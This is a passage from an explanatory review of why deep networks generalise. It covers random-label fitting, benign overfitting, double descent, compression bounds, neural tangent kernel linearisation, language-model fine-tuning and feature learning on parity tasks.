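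The same pattern appears with images. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) used a Gaussian process, a regression method that assigns probabilities directly to functions. Their Gaussian process gives higher probability to smooth functions, which produce similar outputs for similar inputs, but it can fit any labels. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy. With the true labels, it reached 72.8% training accuracy and 54.3% test accuracy.

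The Gaussian process missed more than a quarter of the true training labels, while the networks fitted all of them, although Wilson describes the result as an exact reproduction of the deep-learning one. In their 2021 restatement, Zhang and colleagues came closer by using a kernel method, a form of regression based on similarities between inputs, to fit the true labels perfectly without regularisation. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 46%, about the same as the Gaussian process's. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error was only 1.2%, which shows that models other than deep networks can also fit their training labels perfectly and still generalise.

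Even logistic regression can memorise random labels perfectly, yet classify new images accurately when trained on true labels. Smith and Le (2017) showed this in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using a weakly regularised model with 784 weights and a bias, trained on 800 MNIST images, half of them zeros and half ones. The model had slightly fewer parameters than examples, but a linear classifier can usually fit random two-class labels until there are about twice as many examples as weights.

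Smith and Le distinguished true labels from random ones using only the training data. They computed the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all the weights considered plausible before training. The evidence is high if a large share of those weights fits the labels, and low if only a few finely tuned settings do. It always favoured a coin toss over the model when the labels were random, but strongly favoured the model when the labels were true and regularisation was moderate. Smith and Le concluded in the abstract of the 2018 conference version that "there is no need to rethink anything".

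However, the evidence tracked the test cross-entropy rather than the test accuracy. With very weak regularisation, the model classified new digits well but far too confidently, and the evidence was higher for the coin toss than for the model even though the labels were real. So the evidence separates real from random labels only at suitable regularisation strengths, and a model with low evidence can still classify well.

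### How a perfect fit to noise can be harmless

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training labels perfectly while still predicting well. Linear regression shows how this can happen. If the n training inputs are the rows of a matrix X, and there are more features d than inputs, the equations Xw = y usually have infinitely many solutions for the weights w, where y contains the training labels. If gradient descent starts at w = 0, every step adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so the result has the form w = Xᵀα. Substituting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀα = y, which has a single solution when the training inputs are linearly independent. The resulting w is the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

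Now suppose there are 100 training examples, each with one strong feature, always +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features, which are independent random numbers with variance 1/10,000. The label is the strong feature plus random noise. Each example's pattern of weak features is almost unrelated to any other example's. The minimum-norm solution gives the strong feature a weight close to 1, because one large weight shared by all 100 examples adds less to the norm than fitting each label separately through the weak features. It then fits the noise in each label using that example's pattern of weak features.

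A new input has a different pattern, so those corrections almost cancel out. They add about n/d times the noise variance to the squared error, which here is 1% of that variance. With only 200 weak features, they would add about as much error as the noise itself. Bartlett and colleagues, whose analysis Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise, describe such solutions as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. Fitting the noise is harmless only if there are many more weak directions than examples and the useful signal lies in a few strong directions.

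Deep networks often fall short of this ideal, because fitting noise usually makes their predictions somewhat worse, though it need not ruin them. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, the mislabelled cats in the training set affected the network's predictions on test images. Test error also rose steadily in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the error can peak and fall again

In the classical picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling as the model becomes flexible enough to capture the pattern and rising as it starts to fit noise. In double descent, the error peaks near the point where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. In linear regression, this point comes when the number of parameters equals the number of examples.

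At that point, only one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and those weights may be very large. Suppose two examples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both labels should be 1. The weights (1, 0) fit them exactly. If noise changes the second label to 1.2, the only exact fit becomes (−1, 2). An error of 0.2 in one label moves each weight by 2 because the model has to fit different labels to two nearly identical inputs.

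If the model has a third feature, equal to 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, the examples are no longer nearly identical, and many weight vectors fit them. In the minimum-norm solution, the same error of 0.2 changes each weight by at most 0.1, so the extra parameter has made the fit less sensitive to noise.

The effect can be calculated exactly for independent, normally distributed features. With d features and n examples, label noise adds its variance times d/(n − d − 1) to the squared test error when d is below n − 1, and its variance times n/(d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1. For 100 examples, the multiplier is about 1 with 50 features, 10 with 90, 11 with 110, 1 with 200 and 0.1 with 1,000. These figures cover only the error from label noise. If the extra features dilute the signal, the total error may not fall as far.

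Wilson and Izmailov observed double descent when they widened the layers of ResNet-18, an image network, and trained it on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of images. The peak in test error was especially clear when they shuffled 20% of the labels. When they averaged the predictions of many networks from several separate training runs, the peak disappeared and the error fell steadily with width. We would expect this if each network near the peak fits the noise differently, since averaging cancels much of the variation.

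Carpenter correctly observes that double descent occurs in ordinary regression, and Wilson traces it to work from 1989. Some of the non-neural examples are disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite an analysis by Curth and others in which the second descent disappears for several methods when model size is measured by the effective number of parameters. That analysis does not cover deep networks.

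### Bounds based on compressed size

The preference for simple solutions can also be used to derive a bound on population error. If a rule h is chosen before seeing the n training examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality its population error R(h) exceeds its training error R̂(h) by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). A trained network depends on the data, so the bound has to hold at once for every rule that training might return.

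The solution is to divide the permitted failure probability δ among all the rules. Each rule h gets a weight P(h) before training, with the weights summing to at most 1, and is allowed a failure probability of P(h)δ. Solving exp(−2nt²) = P(h)δ for t gives the margin for that rule. The probability that at least one rule exceeds its margin is then at most δ. The margin for choosing among k models is essentially the special case in which each model has weight 1/k.

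To favour simple rules, let P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of a self-contained description of h. If no complete description is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. It doesn't include the number of parameters or a measure of how many rules the network could have represented. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, if a trained network can be compressed to 10,000 bits, K ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the margin is √(6,934/100,000) = 0.263, or 26 percentage points. A million weights stored at 16 bits each take 16 million bits, and the margin becomes more than 1,000 points. The bound can be below 100% only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

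The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the 50,000 training images, and specifying one takes about 166,000 bits. Almost no random labelling has a much shorter description, so a network that fits one perfectly must also need about 166,000 bits, which makes its margin about 107 points. A network that fits the true labels may need far fewer bits because those labels follow patterns in the images.

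PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one rule to a probability distribution Q over rules. They replace K ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far training has moved Q from the weights P(h) given to the rules before training. If many slightly different networks fit equally well, Q can spread across them. This takes fewer bits than specifying one network exactly, so the bound is tighter.

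For years, such bounds were too loose to be informative about large networks. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size, but called them "far from tight"; their bound on the ImageNet error was 96.5%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made networks much more compressible. They trained each network only within a random low-dimensional subspace around its random initial weights, so a short list of coordinates described the whole network. They then rounded each coordinate to one of a few values and stored the more common values in fewer bits.

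| Dataset | Bound with P fixed before seeing any data | Bound with P fitted to part of the data | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 99.9% |

The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites as evidence that the theory can be surprisingly tight, depends on first fitting P to part of the training data. Much of the learning therefore happens before any bits are counted. Lotfi and colleagues found that they could get similar guarantees by testing the partly trained network on the remaining training images, much like using a validation set. They consider bounds with a fixed P more informative about why networks generalise. With a fixed P, the CIFAR-10 bound is 58.2%, well below the error from guessing but far above that of a good network.

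Later work extended the bounds to language models with billions of parameters. The method had to change because cross-entropy has no upper limit and the words in a document are not independent. According to Wilson, the bounds can become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can often be compressed further. But the generalisation gap is already close to zero for a model that sees each text only once, so the bound matters less than the evidence that large models are compressible.

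### Why training finds compressible networks

A bound of this kind can guarantee that a particular trained network generalises, but it doesn't explain why training produced a compressible network. One possible explanation is that the noisy steps of stochastic gradient descent steer it towards simple solutions. Wilson thinks this effect plays only a minor part. Geiping and colleagues trained large networks almost as well without the noise, by computing each gradient from the full training set. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found some with a low training loss. The networks found by this "guess and check" method generalised about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

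Wilson's explanation is that simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. This connects to the bound through description length. Suppose random weights fit the training data with probability 2^(−k). In a long list of random draws fixed in advance, the first good fit will appear after about 2^k draws, so its position takes only about k bits to write down. That position is enough to specify the network, so if good fits fill a large share of the space, a typical one has a short description.

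The same arithmetic limits the experiment to small problems, because guess and check already needs about a trillion draws if k is 40. The experiment shows that gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation on those problems, but it gives no direct evidence about large networks. Wilson points to indirect evidence, such as the finding by Maddox and colleagues that larger trained networks have fewer directions in which changing the weights sharply raises the loss. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why larger networks should favour simple solutions more strongly.

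Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the role of simplicity. The classical theorems link the simplicity of a class of rules to a small generalisation gap without assuming anything about which rules suit the data. The newer bounds are tight only if some rule that fits the data also has a short description, which is an assumption about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling the preferred rules "simple" makes this assumption look like a general principle of good reasoning. Wilson accepts that the data matter, and argues that real-world data and neural networks share a bias towards short descriptions. Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about whether it explains generalisation or shifts the question to why real data such as photographs and text are so compressible.

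Whether a rule has a short description also depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson replies that switching programming languages adds at most the length of a translating program, typically a few kilobytes, which is negligible compared with terabytes of training data. That is a good answer for large language models but a weaker one for CIFAR-10, where adding two kilobytes to a 10,000-bit description would raise the margin from 26 points to 42.

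Simplicity can also be a poor guide to generalisation, depending on how it is measured. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that transforming the images before fitting a kernel method raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Among solutions that use the same features, one with a smaller norm can be better, but the norm can't be used to tell which features are better.

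### What Wilson considers distinctive about deep networks

Wilson accepts that deep networks differ from other models, and attributes most of the difference to representation learning. A kernel method usually relies on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, whereas a network learns one that suits the task. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to represent them similarly. Some kernel methods also learn their similarity measure, so Wilson calls representation learning only relatively distinctive.

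Another difference is how widely a single design works. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, now handle text, images and many other kinds of data, and a language model trained only on text can make competitive forecasts of numerical time series. Wilson also mentions mode connectivity. Training the same network twice from different starting points gives two solutions that can usually be joined by a path of weights along which the training loss stays close to zero, though networks along the path make different predictions.

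Results on CIFAR-10 suggest how much learned features matter. The kernel method in the 2021 restatement classified 54% of test images correctly from raw pixels. When the images first passed through a convolutional layer with 32,000 random filters, accuracy rose to 83%, close to the 86% of the small Inception network trained without regularisation. Most of that improvement came from the convolutional structure, since the filters were untrained. But accuracy with random filters was still well below the 98.4% of the best network in Recht and colleagues' comparison.

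## How far a trained deep network behaves like logistic regression

When all of a network's layers are trained, the comparison with logistic regression may hold exactly, approximately or only as an analogy, depending on the part of training being compared.

### Linearising a network in its weights

Take a two-class network whose single output f(x; θ) is the log-odds for input x, where θ stands for all the weights. If training moves the weights only a short way from their starting values θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the result well:

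f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes with each weight at θ₀. A linearised network uses the first-order Taylor expansion around θ₀ as the model. Its output is linear in the weights but usually not in the input, so the boundaries between classes can still be curved.

The formula has the same form as w·x + b, with the change in the weights, θ − θ₀, in place of w, the gradient in place of x, and the starting output in place of b. Training a linearised two-class network with cross-entropy loss is therefore exactly logistic regression, with one feature for each weight in the original network and a fixed offset for each input.

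A gradient step on training example i changes the weights by −η(pᵢ − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the gradient at another input x gives the change in that input's log-odds:

change in f(x) = −η(pᵢ − yᵢ) K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel, K, measures the similarity between two inputs. If the model gives too low a probability to "dog" for a photograph of a dog, a training step on that photograph raises the log-odds of "dog" for every other photograph in proportion to the value of K between the two. In a linearised network K never changes, so one could compute all these similarities before training begins. With squared loss and small steps, the final model has the closed form f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), and solving a set of linear equations gives the coefficients αᵢ.

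An ordinary network matches its linearisation only if K barely changes during training, and great width can ensure this. A toy network without any nonlinearity shows why width helps. Let f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢx, where each of the m hidden units has an incoming weight wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, all starting at +1 or −1 at random. At x = 1, the starting output typically has a size of about 1. Suppose training has to raise the output by 1. The smallest overall weight change that does this in the linearised model moves each weight by 1/(2√m). The linearisation ignores the products of the changes to aᵢ and wᵢ, which together contribute 1/(4m) times the starting output. Increasing m from 1 to 10,000 therefore reduces each weight's movement from 0.5 to 0.005, and the error from 25% to 0.0025% of the starting output.

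Jacot and colleagues proved the general result in 2018. If the random starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width and the learning rate is small, the kernel stays constant as the width goes to infinity, and training becomes regression on fixed gradient features. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the scaling matters as much as the width, because if the output weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead, the hidden features keep changing even in an infinitely wide network. The equivalence is therefore exact for a linearised network and, in one particular limit, for a real one. Otherwise it is an approximation that needs checking.

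### What regression on fixed features can predict

Linearised networks are appealing partly because theorists can solve them. Their simplest relative is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the size of the weights. Harvard University's Pehlevan Group studied this method in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), and its notice *A toy model to understand how AI learns* (2026) presents that work as a simple model of learning in AI.

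The central idea is that a limited sample acts like an extra penalty. Suppose there are n examples, and the features are independent with variances v₁, v₂ and so on. For large problems, the fitted weights are on average the ones that unlimited data would give with a larger penalty κ, where

κ · [1 − (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ/(vⱼ + κ)] = λ

With 100 examples, 200 features of variance 1 and no penalty, the solution is κ = 1. A penalty of κ multiplies each true weight by 1/(1 + κ), so the minimum-norm fit recovers half of each weight on average. Replacing λ by κ is the "renormalization" in the title. Similar formulas give the test error, including its double descent. They also apply to linearised networks if the kernel's eigenvalues replace the variances, but ridge regression is only an analogy for a network whose features change during training.

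Linearised networks can also indicate which tasks will be harder for an ordinary network, but they don't reliably predict its accuracy. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) gave the CIFAR-10 images a series of artificial two-class labellings, ordered by how difficult the kernel predicted each to be. As predicted difficulty rose, accuracy fell for both the linearised and the ordinary networks, across one fully connected and two convolutional architectures. On any one labelling, however, the two accuracies could be far apart.

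### Logistic loss and the widest margin

Deep classifiers and logistic regression also share a loss function, cross-entropy, so some of their behaviour is similar even when the network is not linearised. If a weight vector w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. No finite weights therefore minimise the loss, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit.

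Soudry and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the greatest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. As predictions become confident, an example's effect on the weights shrinks exponentially with its log-odds, so the examples closest to the boundary soon dominate the updates and move the boundary away from them.

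The weights converge to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Suppose there is one example of class 1 at (1, 0) and one of class 0 at (0, −2), and the boundary passes through the origin. The maximum-margin boundary is equally far from both points, so its weights point in the direction (2, 1). For confident predictions, cross-entropy is almost the same as the simpler loss exp(−z), where z is the log-odds of the correct class. With that loss and very small steps from w = 0, the weights at time t are w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t). The ratio w₂/w₁ approaches 0.5, but it is 0.65 at t = 100, 0.55 at a million and still 0.525 at a trillion. The weights keep growing throughout, which is one reason why a network becomes more and more confident if it goes on training after it has fitted every example.

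Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), are homogeneous if they have no bias terms. Once such a network fits its training data well enough, the direction of its weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. This is weaker than the result for logistic regression, because that direction need not give the widest possible margin.

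The margin also means something different in a network, because it is relative to the size of the weights in all the layers. Suppose the only training example is (2, 1), with label 1. Logistic regression without a bias ends up with weights in the direction (2, 1). Suppose a network instead multiplies each feature by two weights, so that the log-odds are a₁w₁x₁ + a₂w₂x₂, and all four weights start at the same small positive value. Each product aᵢwᵢ grows at a rate proportional to its own size, and the relative growth rate is twice as high for the first product as for the second, so almost all the weight ends up on the first feature. The two models can represent the same rules and use the same loss, but training produces a different rule in each.

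The maximum-margin result has been proved for logistic regression and, with a weaker conclusion, for homogeneous networks. For networks with bias terms, weight decay or short training, it is at most a rough guide. It has little bearing on a language model that reads each text once and never fits all its data. The result also limits the earlier argument from linearisation, because if the weights grow without bound, any network of finite width must eventually leave the region around θ₀ where the first-order expansion is accurate.

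### The first stage of training

Early in training, some networks resemble an even simpler model that is linear in the inputs themselves. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved this for two-layer fully connected networks and a class of well-behaved input distributions. At the start of training, the network's kernel is close to c·(x·x′) + d for constants c and d, and the first term is the kernel of a linear model. The proof does not require extreme width, and it allows the network to become nonlinear in the inputs later. Hu and colleagues also argue, with experiments, that deeper and convolutional networks can show the same early behaviour.

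Simon and colleagues cite several studies, including one from 2019 by Kalimeris and others, showing that networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. A network with its nonlinearities removed shows one way this can happen. Suppose two independent patterns in the data have strengths 4 and 1, and the network represents each by a product of two weights that starts at 0.001. With squared loss and small steps, the strong pattern is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at time 3.45. At time 1.04, the weak pattern has reached less than 1% of its final strength. In ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, both would approach their final values at the same rate, so the order here comes from the network's depth.

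Under known conditions, the linear model is a good approximation during the first stage of training. The theorem does not establish how long that stage lasts on a realistic task or how much of the final accuracy comes from it.

### A fresh linear approximation at every step

Instead of one expansion around the starting weights, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, make a new one at each training step and add up the results:

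f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₜ ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁)·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

This telescoping model is much more accurate than a single expansion around the start when the weights move far. In the toy network with one hidden unit, suppose both weights go from 1 to 2, so that the output at x = 1 goes from 1 to 4. The single expansion predicts 3, while the telescoping model predicts 3.9 with ten equal steps and 3.99 with a hundred.

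Jeffares and colleagues tested the telescoping model on a three-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to tell threes from fives. At small learning rates the model's error was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single expansion. With AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that takes larger steps, the learning rate had to be smaller for the telescoping model to be as accurate.

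With squared loss, each of the model's predictions is a weighted sum of the training labels plus a term that depends on the starting network. The weights show how much the network averages over its data. Jeffares and colleagues measure this by the effective number of parameters, which is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a set of inputs, where n is the number of training examples. This number is 1 for a model that always predicts the mean label, because each label has a weight of 1/n, and n for the nearest-neighbour rule, which puts all its weight on one label. In networks that show double descent, or grokking (a sudden improvement on test data long after the training data have been fitted), the effective number of parameters behaves differently on training inputs and test inputs, a difference that a plain count of parameters cannot show.

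The telescoping model is an excellent approximation when the steps are small, but almost any smooth model is close to linear over a short enough step, whatever it learns over the whole run. The telescoping model resembles logistic regression much less than the first expansion does, because its features ∇f(x; θₜ₋₁) change at every step, while the features in logistic regression are fixed.

### Fine-tuning language models

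Fine-tuning continues training an already capable model on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The model may need only small changes, so fine-tuning is a natural place to look for linear behaviour.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They framed each task as filling in a blank, for example by adding "It was ___" to a review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". On 12 tasks, regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. On eight of those 12, fine-tuning also met their criteria for kernel behaviour. The criteria were lenient, since the linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement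 from fine-tuning.

Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On film reviews, with 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0%. On classifying questions by type, where the added prompt was only a colon, the scores were 56.0% and 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the weights need to move less. They prove that, in the infinite-width limit, fine-tuning becomes linear if the pretrained model can already solve the prompted task. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also proves that a sufficiently wide pretrained network can be replaced by its linearisation during fine-tuning, but neither theorem shows that a given model is wide enough.

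More recent measurements cover larger models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning them on financial texts with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. The cosine similarity between the kernel and its starting value stayed above 0.99. This measure ignores changes in the kernel's size, and a cosine of 0.99 still allows a component at right angles to the original that is 14% of the kernel's size. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, report that the average weight in each part of LLaMA-3-8B drifted by less than 0.011. Small drift doesn't prove linearity, since many small changes can add up, but they also predicted from their kernel analysis that, in models that read from left to right, training through only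 the last few hundred token positions should be enough. In nearly all their tests, this matched or beat training through every position.

Training can also force a model to stay close to its linearisation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On film reviews, a moderate penalty cut that distance by 87%, from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. But the divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linearisation fell by only 20%. The evidence that fine-tuning needs only small changes to the weights is therefore stronger than the evidence that a linearised model makes the same predictions.

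In this literature, "linear" can also describe how weights change during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems. Most individual weights moved in nearly straight lines over time, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) of around 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for fine-tuning on worked examples. Extrapolating these lines, with regular returns to real training, matched the results of ordinary training 6.1 times faster. This does not make the network a regression, because its output can follow a curve even when the weights move steadily in one direction, as happens in the toy network when its two weights go from 1 to 2.

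### Two informal arguments

If deep networks are so nonlinear, why do linear models reproduce so much of their behaviour? Dmitry Vaintrob's *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, a post from January 2025, suggests that learning may break up into many small linear regressions. The argument needs four assumptions:

- Inside the network, information separates into many features, each in its own low-dimensional linear subspace, and the network processes them alone or in small groups.
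- Within such a subspace, the data are fairly smooth, so a small patch looks flat.
- The signal to be learned is roughly linear on such a patch, even if the labels are discrete.
- Many weight updates noticeably affect only a small cluster of similar examples, such as the texts in which "Obama" follows "Barack".

An update of this kind fits a roughly linear function to a roughly flat patch of data, which is linear regression. This works only if the data form such patches. Randomly placed examples in a space with very many dimensions are all far apart, so they form no useful patches. Vaintrob predicts that a collection of linear regressions, at coarser and finer scales, will describe a network better than a single one.

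Vaintrob calls the argument a "hot take" and is more confident in the assumptions than in the conclusion. Vaintrob also allows that some learning may not be local, such as acquiring a general grasp of logic, and notes that linear regression has succeeded as a model mainly for fairly shallow networks. The argument remains an analogy until someone measures how many examples a typical update affects.

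Some researchers who study the insides of networks make a different claim, that deep networks are almost linear internally. This claim is about features, though, since the map from input to output is plainly nonlinear. On this view, the early layers turn the input into a set of directions, such as one for "wearing sunglasses", and the later layers turn combinations of these directions into an output. Both conversions may be highly nonlinear, but in between one can add, remove or scale a feature by simple vector arithmetic. The evidence includes linear classifiers that extract information from hidden layers, and fine-tuned models that still work after their weights are averaged. This evidence may partly reflect the tools, because linear methods find linear features and can miss nonlinear ones.

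Even if the claim is right, it doesn't imply that training a deep network is the same as fitting a regression on fixed features. For most of training, the network could still be learning the directions that later make its features easy to read.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most direct test is to freeze the gradient features at some point in training and compare the result with normal training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, did this with ResNet20, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the network normally for a while, linearised it around its current weights and finished training the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs (passes over the training set), rather than at the start, cut the error to a third or less. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs gave about the same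 error as training normally to the end.

A regression on gradient features can thus match a deep network on these images if the network has already learned the features. Pretraining has a similar effect. Malladi and colleagues cite experiments by Wei and others in which kernel regression on the gradients of pretrained image networks came within 6 percentage points of full fine-tuning.

Studies differ on how quickly the kernel settles. Fort and colleagues found that it changed rapidly in the first few epochs, then slowly and steadily. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found tasks on which the kernel kept improving at a roughly constant rate for most of training. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so they may both be right, and both found that the kernel does not stay as it was at the start.

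Vyas and colleagues also measured what frozen features cost in data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses, using generated images like those in the Ideal World experiments, and compared it with two kernels, one from the same network at its starting weights and one from its infinite-width limit. In each case the test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples. Small differences in β have large effects:

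| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error | Extra data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, trained normally | 0.307 | 10 times | 1,800 times |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times | 50,000 times |
| Kernel of the network at its starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times | 250,000 times |

The last two columns follow from β if the trend continues. They illustrate why Simon and colleagues say that linearised networks often overestimate how much data a network needs.

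Making the network wider did not close the gap at practical sizes either. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had β values of 0.276 and 0.279. When Vyas and colleagues held the training set at 4,000 images and kept widening the network, its test error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The network therefore did not work best in the infinite-width limit, where the theory becomes exact. Vyas and colleagues present these results as examples and do not claim that every dataset behaves this way.

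With little data, the difference between ordinary networks and linearised ones is often small. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and found that ordinary networks had an advantage mostly on larger training sets. On smaller sets, the weights stayed closer to their starting values. Small training sets may partly explain why the kernel did so well in Malladi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, whose main comparisons used at most 64 examples per class.

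Changing the features can make generalisation worse. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on one of the artificial labellings built from its own starting kernel. The version linearised at the starting weights reached 92.8% test accuracy, while the ordinary network reached only 64.7%. A model linearised around the ordinary network's final weights learned the training labels much faster than the first linearised model, but scored just 57.8% on the test set. Training had rotated the kernel towards the training labels, which made them easier to fit but didn't make new labels easier to predict. The labelling was chosen to favour the starting kernel, so the result is weak evidence about photographs with ordinary labels. It does show that learned features don't always generalise better, and that their advantage on real images depends on something about those images and their labels.

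## The view that deep networks generalise by learning features and algorithms

On some tasks, a network that learns its own features needs far fewer examples than any regression on features chosen in advance. The clearest cases are small tasks with a known target function, where one can calculate exactly how regression on fixed features falls short.

### XOR and parity

Suppose the label is the product of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1. This is a recoded version of the earlier task, called exclusive or (XOR), in which the label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the four input pairs are equally common, neither input is correlated with the label. The gradient of the logistic loss is therefore zero when all the weights are zero, and because the loss is convex, that point is the minimum. At this minimum, logistic regression on the raw inputs gives every pair a probability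 of one half, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Other weights can put three of the four pairs on the correct side of a line, but only at a higher loss. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature with a weight of 5 reduces the loss to 0.007.

Adding the right feature is harder when there are many candidates. Suppose the label is the product of five of 50 inputs, called a parity, but nobody knows which five. A fixed list that covers every possibility needs 2,118,760 features. If all inputs are equally likely, the parities are uncorrelated, so any N fixed features can explain on average at most N/2,118,760 of the variance in a parity. A kernel method in effect has one feature for each training example, so it needs at least 1,059,380 examples to explain half the variance on average.

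Yet the data pin down the answer much sooner. Each example rules out about half of the wrong parities, so after 30 examples there is usually only one left. A network also needs very little machinery to represent it. If s is the sum of the five relevant inputs, five ReLU units are enough:

x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ = −1 + r(s + 5) − 2r(s + 3) + 2r(s + 1) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 3), where r(z) = max(0, z)

A network can therefore build the one feature it needs instead of using two million. Whether gradient descent finds that feature depends on how the network is trained and on what partial information about the feature the labels provide during training.

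### Lazy and rich training

In lazy training, the hidden features barely change, so the network behaves like its linearisation, whereas in rich training the features change to suit the task. Great width can make a network lazy, as the previous section explained, but *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the underlying cause is the scale of the output.

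In one simple example, a model has two weights, u and v, and its output is α(uv − 1). Both weights start at 1, and training has to raise the output from 0 to 1. In the linearised model, each weight moves by 1/(2α), and the neglected product of the two changes adds 1/(4α) to the output. This error is 0.25 when α = 1 and 0.0025 when α = 100, although the model still has just two weights. Chizat and colleagues proved that the same happens in almost any smooth model whose starting output is zero. For a fixed training time, both the movement of the weights and the difference from the linearised output shrink in proportion to 1/α. Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the starting weights is equivalent to multiplying α by four.

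Simon and colleagues repeated one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights of the 200 units grew and clustered around the three directions the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell but the weights hardly moved.

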